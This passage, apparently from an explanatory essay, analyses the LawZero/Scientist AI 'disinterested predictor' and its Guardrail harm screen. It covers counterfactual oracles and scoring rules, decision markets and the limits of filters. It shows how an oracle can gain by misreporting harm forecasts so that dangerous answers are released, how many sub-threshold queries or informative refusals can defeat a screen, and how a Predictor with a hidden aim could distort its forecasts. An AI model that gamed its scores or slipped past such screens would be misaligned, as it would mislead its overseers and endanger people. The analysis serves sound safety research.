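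Even then, the result would be ambiguous. A Predictor that gives 0.52 at position 0 in the random walk has broken the symmetry, but the cause could be an ordinary error or a slight preference for the right. Passing the test would also be inconclusive, because a system that steers to 0 passes, and the auditor can check only the symmetries they think of.

Bengio and colleagues hope instead to design the training process so that it meets the condition. An auditor could then check whether the objective, the update rule or the rule for selecting saved versions depends on the effects of released answers. This is easier than inferring a motive from behaviour, but it requires access to the whole training process, including decisions that engineers made by hand after seeing how an earlier version performed. Even if the auditor found no such dependence, the predictor might still have acquired goals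 that training did not reward.

### The state of the evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets requirements for a system but does not report training one. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes a formal case based on assumptions that the researchers propose to test with experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the work as under way and plan to evaluate each component at increasing scales.

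In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, more researchers and more computing power. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model at the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive in time to matter. Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?*, dated November 2026, still describes a system that researchers are building. No empirical results from a trained Predictor were publicly known by then.

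Some of the assumptions can be tested on a smaller scale. Researchers could ask a model about a claim stated as fact and the same claim attributed to a person, then check whether it distinguishes the two. They could also check whether its probabilities stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a statement. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective could provide evidence about safety and accuracy. But that model would already have learned to imitate human text, whereas Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor from random weights. A bad result might therefore only show that fine-tuning had failed to remove what the model had learned before, though a good one would support the new objective and data format.

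## Asking a blind oracle what its own answer would do

A consequence-blind oracle may know enough about chemistry and human behaviour to forecast harm for a hazard screen, but training it to forecast accurately is difficult. The usual method is to compare forecasts with what happened. A screen that works blocks the most dangerous answers, so they have no consequences to compare with the forecasts.

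### The harm question in an erased episode

Suppose the operators ask the counterfactual oracle two questions at once. Will X, Y and Z produce a deadly toxin? And if people read the answer to that, will somebody be poisoned within a year? The oracle replies with the probabilities o and h. Let F be 1 if the procedure works, and let H be 1 if there is a poisoning. The oracle earns a score only after an erasure, so its reward is

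R = I_E · [S(F, o) + S(H, h)].

In an invented example, the probability of a poisoning is 0.30 if the person who asked reads the answer and 0.01 if nobody does. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the grader records a poisoning in 1% of the scored episodes, and h = 0.01 earns the best expected score. An oracle that reported 0.30, the figure the screen needs, would score 0.29² ≈ 0.084 worse per episode on average than one that reported 0.01, so training would teach it not to report 0.30.

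Rewording the question to stress "if people read the answer" doesn't help, because the grader has only the outcome of an episode in which nobody read it. If the operators tell the grader to skip questions with a false premise, it never scores h, so h could be any number.

Armstrong and O'Rourke met a harmless version of this problem with medical treatments, which somebody has to test for real after an erasure. That is reasonable for a promising drug, which people would want to test anyway. The harm question requires testing the dangerous answer instead, which means giving it to the person who asked. But in an erasure nobody receives the answer, so the operators of a single oracle cannot meet this condition even if they are willing to.

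### A second oracle for harm

The obvious repair is to use two oracles. A chemistry oracle answers the toxin question, and the operators then shut that oracle down. Before anyone reads the answer, they pass it to a harm oracle, which reports h, the probability of a poisoning if the answer is released. A random draw then decides whether people see h. Usually they see it and use it to decide what to do with the toxin answer, and the harm oracle gets a reward of zero. Occasionally the draw erases h before anyone sees it, and a grader scores it a year later.

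This hides the forecast instead of the answer, so the answer can go out in an episode that the grader scores. Some rule has to determine whether it does. The rule cannot depend on h, because a forecast that influences the decision has not been erased. If E now stands for the erasure of h, the harm oracle's reward is

R = I_E · I_release · S(H, h),

and its best report is E(H | E, release), the rate of poisonings among the answers that the rule releases.

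How useful that rate is depends on the rule operators follow when a forecast is erased. If they always withhold the answer, as a cautious operator would, no forecast is ever scored. If they always release it, the harm oracle learns quickly, but they send out every pathogen genome whose forecast happens to be erased. If they use their own judgement, they will mostly release answers to people who seem trustworthy. The harm oracle then learns how often such people poison somebody, but gets no score for its forecasts about everyone else, for whom the screen needs it most.

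To get scores for those cases, the operators must sometimes release answers they would rather withhold. A random draw is the cleanest way to choose which, since it doesn't favour any kind of asker. Armstrong and O'Rourke's randomly chosen research project served a similar purpose, but releasing a bad answer may kill someone rather than just waste a grant.

If people stop erasing h, act on every forecast, and score the harm oracle only when they release the answer, the oracle can gain by misreporting h. Suppose they release an answer whenever h is 5% or less, and the oracle gets zero for an answer they withhold. Under the quadratic score −(H − h)², the expected score for a released answer is negative unless the outcome is certain, so the oracle does best to report more than 5% for everything, which blocks harmless answers along with dangerous ones. Adding a constant to a proper scoring rule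 normally doesn't change the best report, but here adding 1 makes matters worse by rewarding the oracle for getting dangerous answers released. If the true probability of harm is 0.30, an honest report still earns zero because the operators withhold the answer, but a report of 0.05 gets the answer released and earns 1 − 0.21 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.73 on average.

### What honest forecasts for every option require

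Researchers know this problem from *decision markets*. In these markets, forecasters predict the outcome of each option, somebody picks one, and only that option's outcome becomes known. Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the bets on every option not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this goes wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind power.

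The market pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. It currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both forecasts honestly, the company builds wind turbines, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

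Othman and Sandholm had already shown the underlying difficulty for a single expert in 2010. If the decision maker always picks an option deterministically, no way of rewarding the expert makes honesty about every option the uniquely best policy. The same Harvard and Microsoft group developed the theory for markets in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), and the 2014 paper gives the exact conditions.

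Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a scoring formula *strictly proper* together if a report's expected score does not depend on the probabilities with which the decision maker picks the options, and the honest report earns more than any other. They prove that this is possible only if every option has a positive probability after every possible forecast. Suppose some forecast leads a screen to release an answer with probability zero, and take two forecasters who agree on everything except how much harm the release would do. Since there will be no outcome of a release to score, any given report has the same expected score for both forecasters. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports differ.

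Positive probabilities are also enough, if the decision maker divides an ordinary proper score by the probability of the option taken. Let h₁ be the forecast of harm if the screen releases the answer and h₀ the forecast if it withholds it, and let r be the probability of release. Write S̄₁(h₁) and S̄₀(h₀) for the expected quadratic scores of these forecasts in the two cases. The forecaster can expect

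r · S̄₁(h₁)/r + (1 − r) · S̄₀(h₀)/(1 − r) = S̄₁(h₁) + S̄₀(h₀).

The release probability cancels, so the forecaster can't gain by raising or lowering it, and it gets the best score on each forecast by reporting honestly. If r is zero, the release never happens and h₁ drops out of the sum. Chen and colleagues' general formula allows other ways of combining the scores for different options, but it still divides the part that depends on the observed outcome by the probability of the option taken.

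They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the marked question's score is divided by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

This result relaxes the two-oracle design. People may read the harm forecast and lower the chance of release in response, but never to zero. They can choose the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as all are positive, and use them to calculate the scores. The probability of the option they prefer can be as close to 1 as they want.

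### What the releases would cost

Even a very small probability of release adds up over many answers. Suppose a screen would withhold 10,000 answers a year, but instead releases each with probability 0.001. About 10 go out. If each release has a 30% chance of causing harm, the operators should expect about 3 harmful events a year. Each of the 10 scores counts 1,000 times, to make up for the 9,990 withheld answers that produced no score.

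The harm oracle can't learn much from ten scores. Over the year, an oracle that correctly forecasts 30% for each of these answers gets a weighted total that is on average 100 higher than that of an oracle that forecasts 20%. But the difference depends on which few answers go out and what their readers do, and its standard deviation is about 290. The average advantage would reach twice the standard deviation only after roughly 340 releases and 100 harmful events.

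Lowering the release probability does not reduce the expected harm per scored forecast. At 0.0001, the operators expect one release and 0.3 harmful events in 10,000 answers, and they multiply the score by 10,000. Collecting the same number of scores also takes ten times as many answers as at 0.001. Hudson (2024) makes the general point in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in machine learning, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

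The operators could release answers less often when the forecast of harm is higher, perhaps one in ten of those with a forecast of 0.1% and one in a million of those with a forecast of 30%. This is allowed, and much less harmful. But nearly all the scores would then come from mild cases, so the harm oracle's forecasts for the worst answers would in practice be guesses based on the mild ones.

The operators might also not follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to risk an option known to be bad is "possibly noncredible". If the operators always overrule the draw when it selects the release of a pathogen's genome, the real probability of release is zero, whatever they announced. The announcement might be enough for a human expert, because Chen and colleagues require only that the expert believe the scoring will be strictly proper. Their experts already have beliefs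 about each option, so the score only has to elicit them. A neural network trained on the scores must also learn from them what each option would do, and it cannot learn from releases that never take place.

### Results that avoid random release

Some of the theory's results do without random choice, but each gives up something that a hazard screen would want.

Chen and colleagues identify one exception, which applies when there is only a single expert. The decision maker may then rule out an option completely after certain forecasts, provided that the scoring formula is flat with respect to that option at those points. For example, a screen could be set up to refuse outright when harm is forecast as certain, but at a forecast of 99.9% it would again need some chance of release. Arbitrarily close to every forecast that permits a complete refusal, there is one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues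 doubt that the exception has any practical use.

Another approach is to ask the expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each option. The company could offer a consultant a percentage of its profit and then do what the consultant advises. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists for any decision maker who wants to maximise an expected value, and for some others. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show what form such a reward must take. The decision maker gives or sells the expert shares in the project, and can find out how much the expert thinks the project will be worth by offering the shares at a range of prices.

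This method can reveal only the expected value of the recommended option's outcome. Paying the expert for accurate predictions of any other detail would tempt it to recommend options that are easy to predict. Suppose the best option leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another certainly leads to a bad one. Under a version of the quadratic score that gives a perfect forecast 1, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one. In a hazard screen, therefore, the expert's pay could not depend on the accuracy of its probability of a poisoning. The operators would also have to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson notes is often difficult. Above all, giving the oracle a share in the outcome gives it the stake its designers wanted to remove.

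Hudson's own solution keeps the forecasts but makes two or more predictors compete. Each forecasts the result of every option, and its score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable option, because all the predictors' accuracy rises together and its score stays the same. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and has an honest forecast for it, without any randomisation. In a toy environment, training on this score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

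Predictors have no positive reason to be honest about an option that the decision maker rejects, because those forecasts are never scored. They do have a reason not to exaggerate wildly. Suppose withholding an answer carries a 1% risk of harm and releasing it carries a 30% risk, and the screen picks the safer option, using the lowest forecast of harm for each. If both predictors put the harm from release at 50%, the screen withholds the answer and neither can gain by changing its forecast. To exploit the other's error, a predictor would first have to get the answer released by forecasting harm below 1%, which is further from the truth than 50% is. This strategy works only when the other predictor's forecast exceeds 59%, so any shared forecast between 1% and 59% can be stable. The predictors avoid going higher because a rival could then gain by getting the screen to release a dangerous answer.

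If the screen only has to choose correctly, this may be good enough, since in equilibrium it does withhold the answer. But Hudson's theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, including those for the option that nobody ever tries. The proof of Hudson's stricter version, which rewards honesty about every option, relies heavily on the same assumption. In that version, the decision maker always picks an option that the predictors disagree about, if there is one. Predictors with imperfect knowledge often disagree, and if two of them disagreed about the danger of releasing a pathogen's genome, this rule could make the screen release it.

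### Extrapolating from what has already happened

The remaining possibility is to learn from existing records how people and chemicals behave, and use that to work out what a release would do, so that nobody has to release anything dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intend their Predictor to handle the effects of its own answers this way, and their technical paper sets out two requirements for doing so.

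Under Requirement 3.28, training must teach the Predictor to correctly answer interventional queries about its own released answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the form of these queries with statements in do-notation, generated from small pieces of a causal model. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a published forecast changes the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. For example, operators might tell volunteers which of two queues is likely to be shorter and record how many switch.

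Under Requirement 3.32, every future event must share its causal mechanism with some past event. The model must not use one mechanism for how people responded to advice in its historical records and another for how they respond to its own answers. More data can change which mechanism the Predictor infers, but it must apply the same one to both.

Take the toxin question from somebody about whom nothing is known. As an illustration, suppose court records and surveys indicate that one such person in 1,000 wants to poison someone. Past cases suggest that 40% of these people would go ahead if an expert told them the recipe had a 70% chance of working, and 5% would try it anyway. The chemistry supplies the 0.7. The probability of a poisoning is then

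0.001 × 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.00028

if the system releases the answer, and 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.000035 if it doesn't. The release adds about one poisoning for every 4,000 such questions. No poisoner has ever received an answer from this system, but each number in the calculation comes from something that has already happened.

Sharing mechanisms also makes some errors easier to detect. A Predictor that underestimated how often people act on dangerous advice would also fit less well to the records of people who got such advice from books or accomplices, and training on those records would correct it. The harm oracle had no such check, because its forecasts about a release could be wrong without affecting any other score.

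The choice of past event is the weak point. The 40% comes from people who trusted a human expert or a book. If people trust a highly accurate machine more, and 80% of would-be poisoners go ahead, the release adds one poisoning for every 1,900 questions instead of one for every 4,000. The requirement would still hold, because the same psychology could produce both figures, but the records might not show how people with that psychology respond to something new. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not establish whether the finite dataset contains enough information for even the ideal posterior to recognise the relevant hazards.

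### Forecasts that nobody can check

Fornasiere and colleagues would have another instance of the system estimate the harm that answering a query could cause. This instance would do the harm oracle's job without scores from real releases, so the screen would depend on getting accurate replies to such counterfactual questions, which they call an open problem.

Researchers could partly check the Predictor by keeping the records of some past publications out of its training data, then testing whether it forecasts what people did with those publications. Somebody considered most of them safe enough to publish, so the test would contain few cases like the ones a screen most needs to stop. The toy situations have the same limitation. If a Predictor correctly forecasts how volunteers choose between queues, that shows it can interpret the question, but it is little evidence that it can predict what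 poisoners would do.

Good average performance also gives little assurance that the Predictor will judge dangerous answers correctly. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare, assuming training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the queries people ask. With one choice of their threshold, an answer is overconfident if it gives a probability below 5% where the ideal posterior gives more than 10%, or above 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%. But such answers are rare only as a share of all queries. If one query in 100,000 concerns the harm from an actually dangerous answer, a Predictor that is overconfident on only one query in 100,000 could still be wrong about every query of that kind.

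The outcomes of real releases can go into the dataset for a later training run, but they correct only forecasts of harm that are too low. Suppose the screen releases an answer whenever the forecast is below 5%. If the forecast for some kind of answer is 2% and the true rate is 20%, the screen releases the answers, and the error will probably show up in the records after a dozen or so releases, by which time a few people have been poisoned. If the forecast is 20% and the true rate is 2%, the screen withholds the answers, so the records contain no evidence that the chemists who asked could safely have received them.

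## Deciding whether to release an answer

Even when the forecast of harm is uncertain, the system must either release the answer or withhold it. Some screens make no forecast and check only what the answer contains.

### Screening content and screening consequences

A content screen checks whether a text belongs to a forbidden category, such as "contains a working recipe for a toxin". A consequence screen forecasts what will happen if the text is released. Both would block the genome of a lethal pathogen, but they can give different results on the toxin question. The oracle's whole answer may be "0.7", which belongs to no forbidden category. A content screen that also reads the question will detect the toxin, but it will treat the frightened chemist and the poisoner alike, and it will block a procedure that anyone can find in a textbook. A consequence screen can take into account who is asking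 and what they could have done without the answer. It can also block a text with no forbidden content, such as a forecast that would start a bank run.

The main advantage of a content screen is that developers can test it without releasing anything dangerous. A chemist can mark which of a thousand texts contain a working recipe, and developers can then measure how often the screen's results match the chemist's. Scoring forecasts of harm directly would require releasing dangerous answers. But a content screen still relies on a forecast of harm. The people who drew up the forbidden categories made that forecast in advance for a typical reader, and the screen applies it to everyone.

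Developers of language models usually screen content with classifiers, which they add after safety training, as LawZero notes. A classifier checks the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks whatever it places in a forbidden category. Its main drawbacks are wrongful refusals and extra computing. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its classifier catches all ten but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. About 1,000 harmless requests are then refused each day, and 99% of all refusals are mistakes. If the classifier does a tenth as much computing per request as the main model, it adds 10% to the total. A consequence screen that uses the oracle itself needs more computing, because it requires at least three queries instead of one: the original question, a forecast of harm if the answer is released, and a forecast of harm if it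 is withheld.

### The Guardrail rule

In Scientist AI, the Scaffold makes this decision with forecasts from the Predictor, which is called the Guardrail when it does this job. The designers first choose a harmful event, H. For each answer q that the Scaffold might release, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if q goes out and the probability of H if the system abstains. The Scaffold compares the two on the log-odds scale, where

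logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An even chance has log-odds of zero, and each step of about 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten. The score for releasing q in answer to the query (x, y) is

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))),

where c is the context, which includes the question and may include earlier ones. The Scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers set, and releases it otherwise.

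The rule counts only the harm that a release adds. If a poisoner would go ahead anyway and the answer makes no difference to the result, Δ is zero and the system releases the answer. An answer that makes H less likely also scores zero, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero. The definition allows α to be zero, but the system would then withhold every answer, even the answer to 2 + 2, because Δ is never negative.

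LawZero applies the rule to a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to the designated harm. LawZero considers that much too high, so the Scaffold abstains. The example doesn't give the probability of harm if the system abstains, which the rule also needs. If it is 1%, then

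Δ = logit(0.30) − logit(0.01) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.

The table compares this with three other cases. Only the 30% figure comes from LawZero. The third row uses the earlier example of a toxin question from an unknown person.

| Case | Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it answers | Added risk | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero's toxin question | 1% | 30% | 29 percentage points | 3.75 |
| A very rare harm | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million | 4.61 |
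| Toxin question from an unknown person | 0.0035% | 0.028% | About 1 in 4,000 | 2.08 |
| A common harm | 50% | 52% | 2 percentage points | 0.08 |

The answer that raises the risk of a very rare harm from one in a billion to one in ten million scores higher than the answer to LawZero's toxin question, although the toxin answer adds nearly three million times as much risk. No single threshold can therefore withhold the toxin answer and release the other. If α is 4, the Scaffold releases the toxin answer and withholds the one about the very rare harm. If α is 0.1, it withholds both, along with the answer to the unknown person, who is very probably harmless. But it releases the answer in the last row, which adds far more risk than the answer to the unknown person does.

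This ordering can make sense if the rare harm is very large. Suppose it would kill ten million people, while the toxin would kill one. Releasing the answer then adds about one expected death in the rare case and 0.29 in the toxin case, so the rare case is worse. But Δ depends only on probabilities, and would be the same if the rare harm were a broken window. The designers have to allow for severity when they choose H and α, and a threshold that suits one kind of harm may be badly wrong for another.

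Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to a range from ε to 1 − ε before taking log-odds, so that the results stay finite. If ε is one in a million, the two risks in the second row both become one in a million, Δ falls to zero and the answer is released. A much smaller ε preserves the difference, but the Scaffold then depends on a network to distinguish one in a billion from one in ten million. The earlier result about overconfident answers gives little reassurance here because, with the thresholds used there, a low forecast counts as overconfident only if the ideal posterior is above 10%. Mistaking one of these tiny probabilities for the other would not count.

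### Many releases, each below the threshold

Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers that each score 0.09, so every one passes. If their effects on the log-odds add up, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds of H by about 8,100. This raises a risk of one in a million to about 0.8%.

The effects might add up in this way if each answer supplied another step of a difficult procedure, so that every step made the rest more useful. If instead each answer independently added the same small amount of risk as the first, 100 of them would still raise the risk tenfold, from one in a million to about ten in a million, even though every answer passed screening.

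When the context includes the earlier releases, the rule can even become more lenient as the danger grows. It compares releasing the next answer with withholding it, given everything already released. In the independent case, the first release scores 0.09 but the hundredth scores only about 0.009, because by then the same added risk is small compared with the risk the earlier answers created.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, which limits how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H compared with a system that always abstains. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays below this limit, even if the Predictor matches the ideal posterior exactly. Someone must check or assume that it does for each harm and each deployment.

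One suggestion is to treat A_safe as a budget and divide it among the releases. This requires knowing how each release's score relates to the total, and an equal division can make the threshold absurdly strict. If A_safe is 0.5 and the system will release a million answers, each may score at most 0.0000005, and no forecast of human behaviour is that precise.

An online budget, which deducts the risk each released answer adds, seems more practical. Most answers would add almost no risk, leaving most of the budget for the few that matter. But if answers to other people used up the budget in June, a chemist who asked in July would get no answer. Resetting the budget for each new conversation avoids this but ignores risks that build up across conversations. Bengio and colleagues leave resets, running totals and changing thresholds to future work.

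### What a refusal tells the person asking

A refusal can reveal the answer, as silence did when the operators forbade the oracle to say "yes". Suppose a poisoner has many candidate recipes and knows that the Predictor would give one in ten a 55% chance of working and the rest a 1% chance, but doesn't know which are which. Before asking, the poisoner should therefore give each recipe a 6.4% chance. The Scaffold releases the 1% forecasts, since they would discourage anyone from trying those recipes, and withholds the 55% forecasts. When the system refuses to discuss a recipe, the poisoner learns that it has a 55% chance of working.

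A Predictor that understands people would foresee this. Its estimate of the harm if the system abstains should include what the poisoner will conclude from the abstention. That estimate might then be 25% instead of 1%, and the score would be

Δ = logit(0.30) − logit(0.25) ≈ 0.25.

With α at 1, the Scaffold would release the answer, because withholding it hardly helps. The more a refusal reveals, then, the more the rule favors releasing the dangerous number. But if the system regularly answered such questions, refusals would no longer indicate a working recipe, the harm from abstaining would fall, and the rule would favor refusing again. The formula doesn't resolve this circularity, because it varies the response to one query while holding the system's rule for all other queries fixed.

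Database researchers met the same problem with private records. A database might allow users to ask for sums and maximums but refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's individual value. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example he credits to Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three private numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the database refuses. If the largest were 7, the database would have answered, because the user could not tell whose number it was. The only maximum that would reveal anybody's value is 5, since all three numbers must then be 5. The user can therefore infer all three values from the refusal.

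A refusal can also become informative later. In another of the slides' examples, the private numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and gets a refusal, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The user then learns that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

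Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to make refusals uninformative. The database may decide whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers already given, which the user already has. The user could then predict a refusal without seeing the private data, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data. In the example with the sum of 15, the database would have to refuse the question about the maximum whatever the three numbers were, because for all the user knows they might all be 5. It would therefore refuse even when the maximum is 7 and the answer would be harmless.

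To meet the same condition, an oracle's screen would have to decide before the oracle's answer could influence the decision. The Scaffold could get a harm forecast for every answer the Predictor might give to the toxin question, and refuse if any of them would be too dangerous to release. This isn't quite enough, because the harm forecasts also come from the Predictor. If it assigns a high probability to the recipe working, it will forecast more poisonings after any given answer than if it assigns a low one. The Scaffold would therefore have to get one forecast that assumes the recipe works and another that assumes it fails, and act on the worse of the two.

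A screen like this would refuse all the poisoner's recipes, including the 90% that almost certainly don't work. The poisoner would learn nothing and would still give each recipe a 6.4% chance of working. The chemist who wants to avoid making the toxin by accident would also learn nothing, even about a harmless procedure. The designers could compromise by withholding every forecast of 55% and a random half of the forecasts of 1%. A refusal would then raise the poisoner's estimate from 6.4% to about 11%, while half the harmless procedures would still get an answer. The random choice must stay the same whenever somebody repeats the question, or the poisoner could ask again until the system answered.

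Screening the person asking reveals less information than screening the answer. If the Scaffold decides based on a chemist's credentials before it looks at the answer, a refusal reveals only that the chemist lacked the credentials. The hard part is then deciding whom to trust.

### When silence does harm

The Guardrail rule treats abstention as the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say this assumes that nothing much happens when the system abstains, and that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

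The rule can handle some of these cases if H covers the right harms. In the earlier illustration, answering an unknown person's toxin question raised the chance of a deliberate poisoning from 0.000035 to 0.00028. Suppose the answer would also warn careless chemists, reducing the chance of an accidental poisoning from 0.0005 to 0.0001. If H covers every poisoning, answering lowers the total risk from 0.000535 to 0.00038, so Δ is zero and the system releases the answer. If H covers only deliberate poisonings, Δ is 2.08, and any threshold below that will block the answer, so the screen would cause more people to be poisoned.

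Benefits outside H don't count. If H is a poisoning, an answer that would save a thousand people from a flood gets no credit for saving them. Designers could widen H to cover deaths from any cause, but each forecast would then have to account for much more of the world, and the effect of any one answer would be harder to detect.

Abstention is an even less obvious default when the Guardrail supervises a system that acts. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. If the agent doesn't install it, the vulnerability remains, and somebody may exploit it that night. The design therefore has options besides releasing and withholding. The surrounding software can ask for a revised plan, allow the action with extra controls, pass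 the decision to a person or switch to a fallback prepared in advance. Those options help only if somebody has worked out beforehand which fallback is safe.

### Choosing the harm

People must choose H because it is a judgement about what matters. Bengio and colleagues allow them to state it in ordinary language. If the wording is ambiguous, the Predictor should give some probability to each plausible reading, so a dangerous reading will raise the forecast of harm and make the Scaffold more likely to abstain.

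They concede that finding the right H is very difficult, and that a definition that held up even when a powerful system tried to satisfy only its letter would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H can be imperfect here because only the Guardrail and their analysis of the system use it. The Predictor isn't trained to avoid H, so it has no incentive to look for loopholes. That is a good answer for the Predictor, but users may look for loopholes themselves. If H is "somebody dies of poisoning", it doesn't cover the harm intended by a user who wants to blind someone.

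The scope of H can matter as much as its meaning. For the unknown person's toxin question, H might be that this person poisons somebody, or that anybody in the country does so this year. Suppose the second event has a 50% chance anyway. The answer then scores 2.08 under the narrow definition but only about 0.0005 under the broad one, although it does the same harm. An advantage of the broad definition is that it would let this answer through while still blocking LawZero's toxin answer for any α up to about 0.6. But it can miss risk that accumulates over many releases. After 4,000 releases like the one to the unknown person, the chance of a poisoning in the country would be about 81%, though none of them would have scored more than 0.0005.

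*AI Safety* also leaves it to people to define unacceptable harms, set the thresholds and choose which decisions need human approval, but it doesn't say which people. A company that sells answers has a reason to choose a narrow H and a high α, since every refusal disappoints a customer. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold's criteria to be explicit and audited, which would at least let outsiders see the company's choices.

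### Who is able to judge

The screener needs to understand the answer well enough to see what somebody could do with it. A separate filter that knows less chemistry than the oracle may not recognise a dangerous procedure. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, on cryptographic assumptions, that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety in general. Human experts have a similar difficulty when the oracle knows more than they do, and they can't read millions of answers a day. A separate filter as capable as the oracle would understand the answers, but its makers would have to show that the filter was trustworthy.

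Scientist AI avoids the gap in knowledge by having the Predictor assess its own answers, but a hidden aim could then distort its forecasts of harm as well. *AI Safety* would supplement these forecasts with independent verifiers, conventional software checks and human review. These may catch cruder failures, such as a request from an unauthorised user, but they can't check every forecast about difficult chemistry. For the forecasts they can't check, the design relies on an argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with such an aim.

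### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with the Guardrail in place, deploying it would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with deploying a system that always abstains. They calculate this rise using the ideal posterior, Pₙ. Their theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any step.

The proof sorts Predictors into *loss bands*, which are groups with nearly the same value of the training objective, J. Predictors in one band are about equally far from the ideal posterior overall, though they may make quite different mistakes. Before training starts, the network's weights are random, and some fraction of the possible networks in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may then favour dangerous networks over harmless ones in the same band. C_bad is a limit on how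 many times larger the dangerous fraction can become in any band at any step. At every step t,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The proof starts with the dangerous fraction within each band, which is at most R_shell before training and so at most C_bad · R_shell afterwards. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to have reached each band, so it can't exceed the same limit. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

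The theorem depends on the assumptions that C_bad exists and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. It doesn't show that either R_shell or C_bad is small. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

R_shell is expected to be small because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental health chatbot with the Predictor as its Guardrail. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might have to influence each one gradually over 100 critical turns, and the Guardrail would have to misjudge every turn. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that these numbers are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume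 independence.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because one fault can cause all 10,000. A Predictor could learn a lot about the world and still forecast the same harm whether or not the system releases its answer. Δ would then be zero for every query, and the Guardrail would let everything through. If one Predictor in a million in some band has this fault, and its releases do enough damage to count as dangerous, R_shell is at least one in a million, which is far higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

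The choice of starting point may not help either. Bengio and colleagues suggest that networks whose first forecasts are all near 50% are less likely to give a falsely low risk. That would help a screen that uses only the risk after release, but the Guardrail uses the difference between two forecasts, which is zero when both are 50%. An untrained network does little damage this way because its answers are worthless. A network that learns chemistry before it learns how people react to its answers is more worrying.

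The design works against this by requiring the training objective to give more than negligible weight to the questions that the Guardrail asks. A Predictor that ignores the effect of release should therefore have a higher loss, and would tend to fall outside the most accurate bands. But Bengio and colleagues recognise in an appendix that their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can fail if the relevant mistakes hardly affect the loss and many networks share them. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

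C_bad depends on the training process. Bengio and colleagues expect consequence-invariant training to favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That could happen only if a feature that training responds to, such as the size of the corrections or the shape of the loss around a network, were a good indicator of danger. They propose to test this by comparing networks with similar losses and checking whether these features predict a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If the features do predict it, C_bad may be large.

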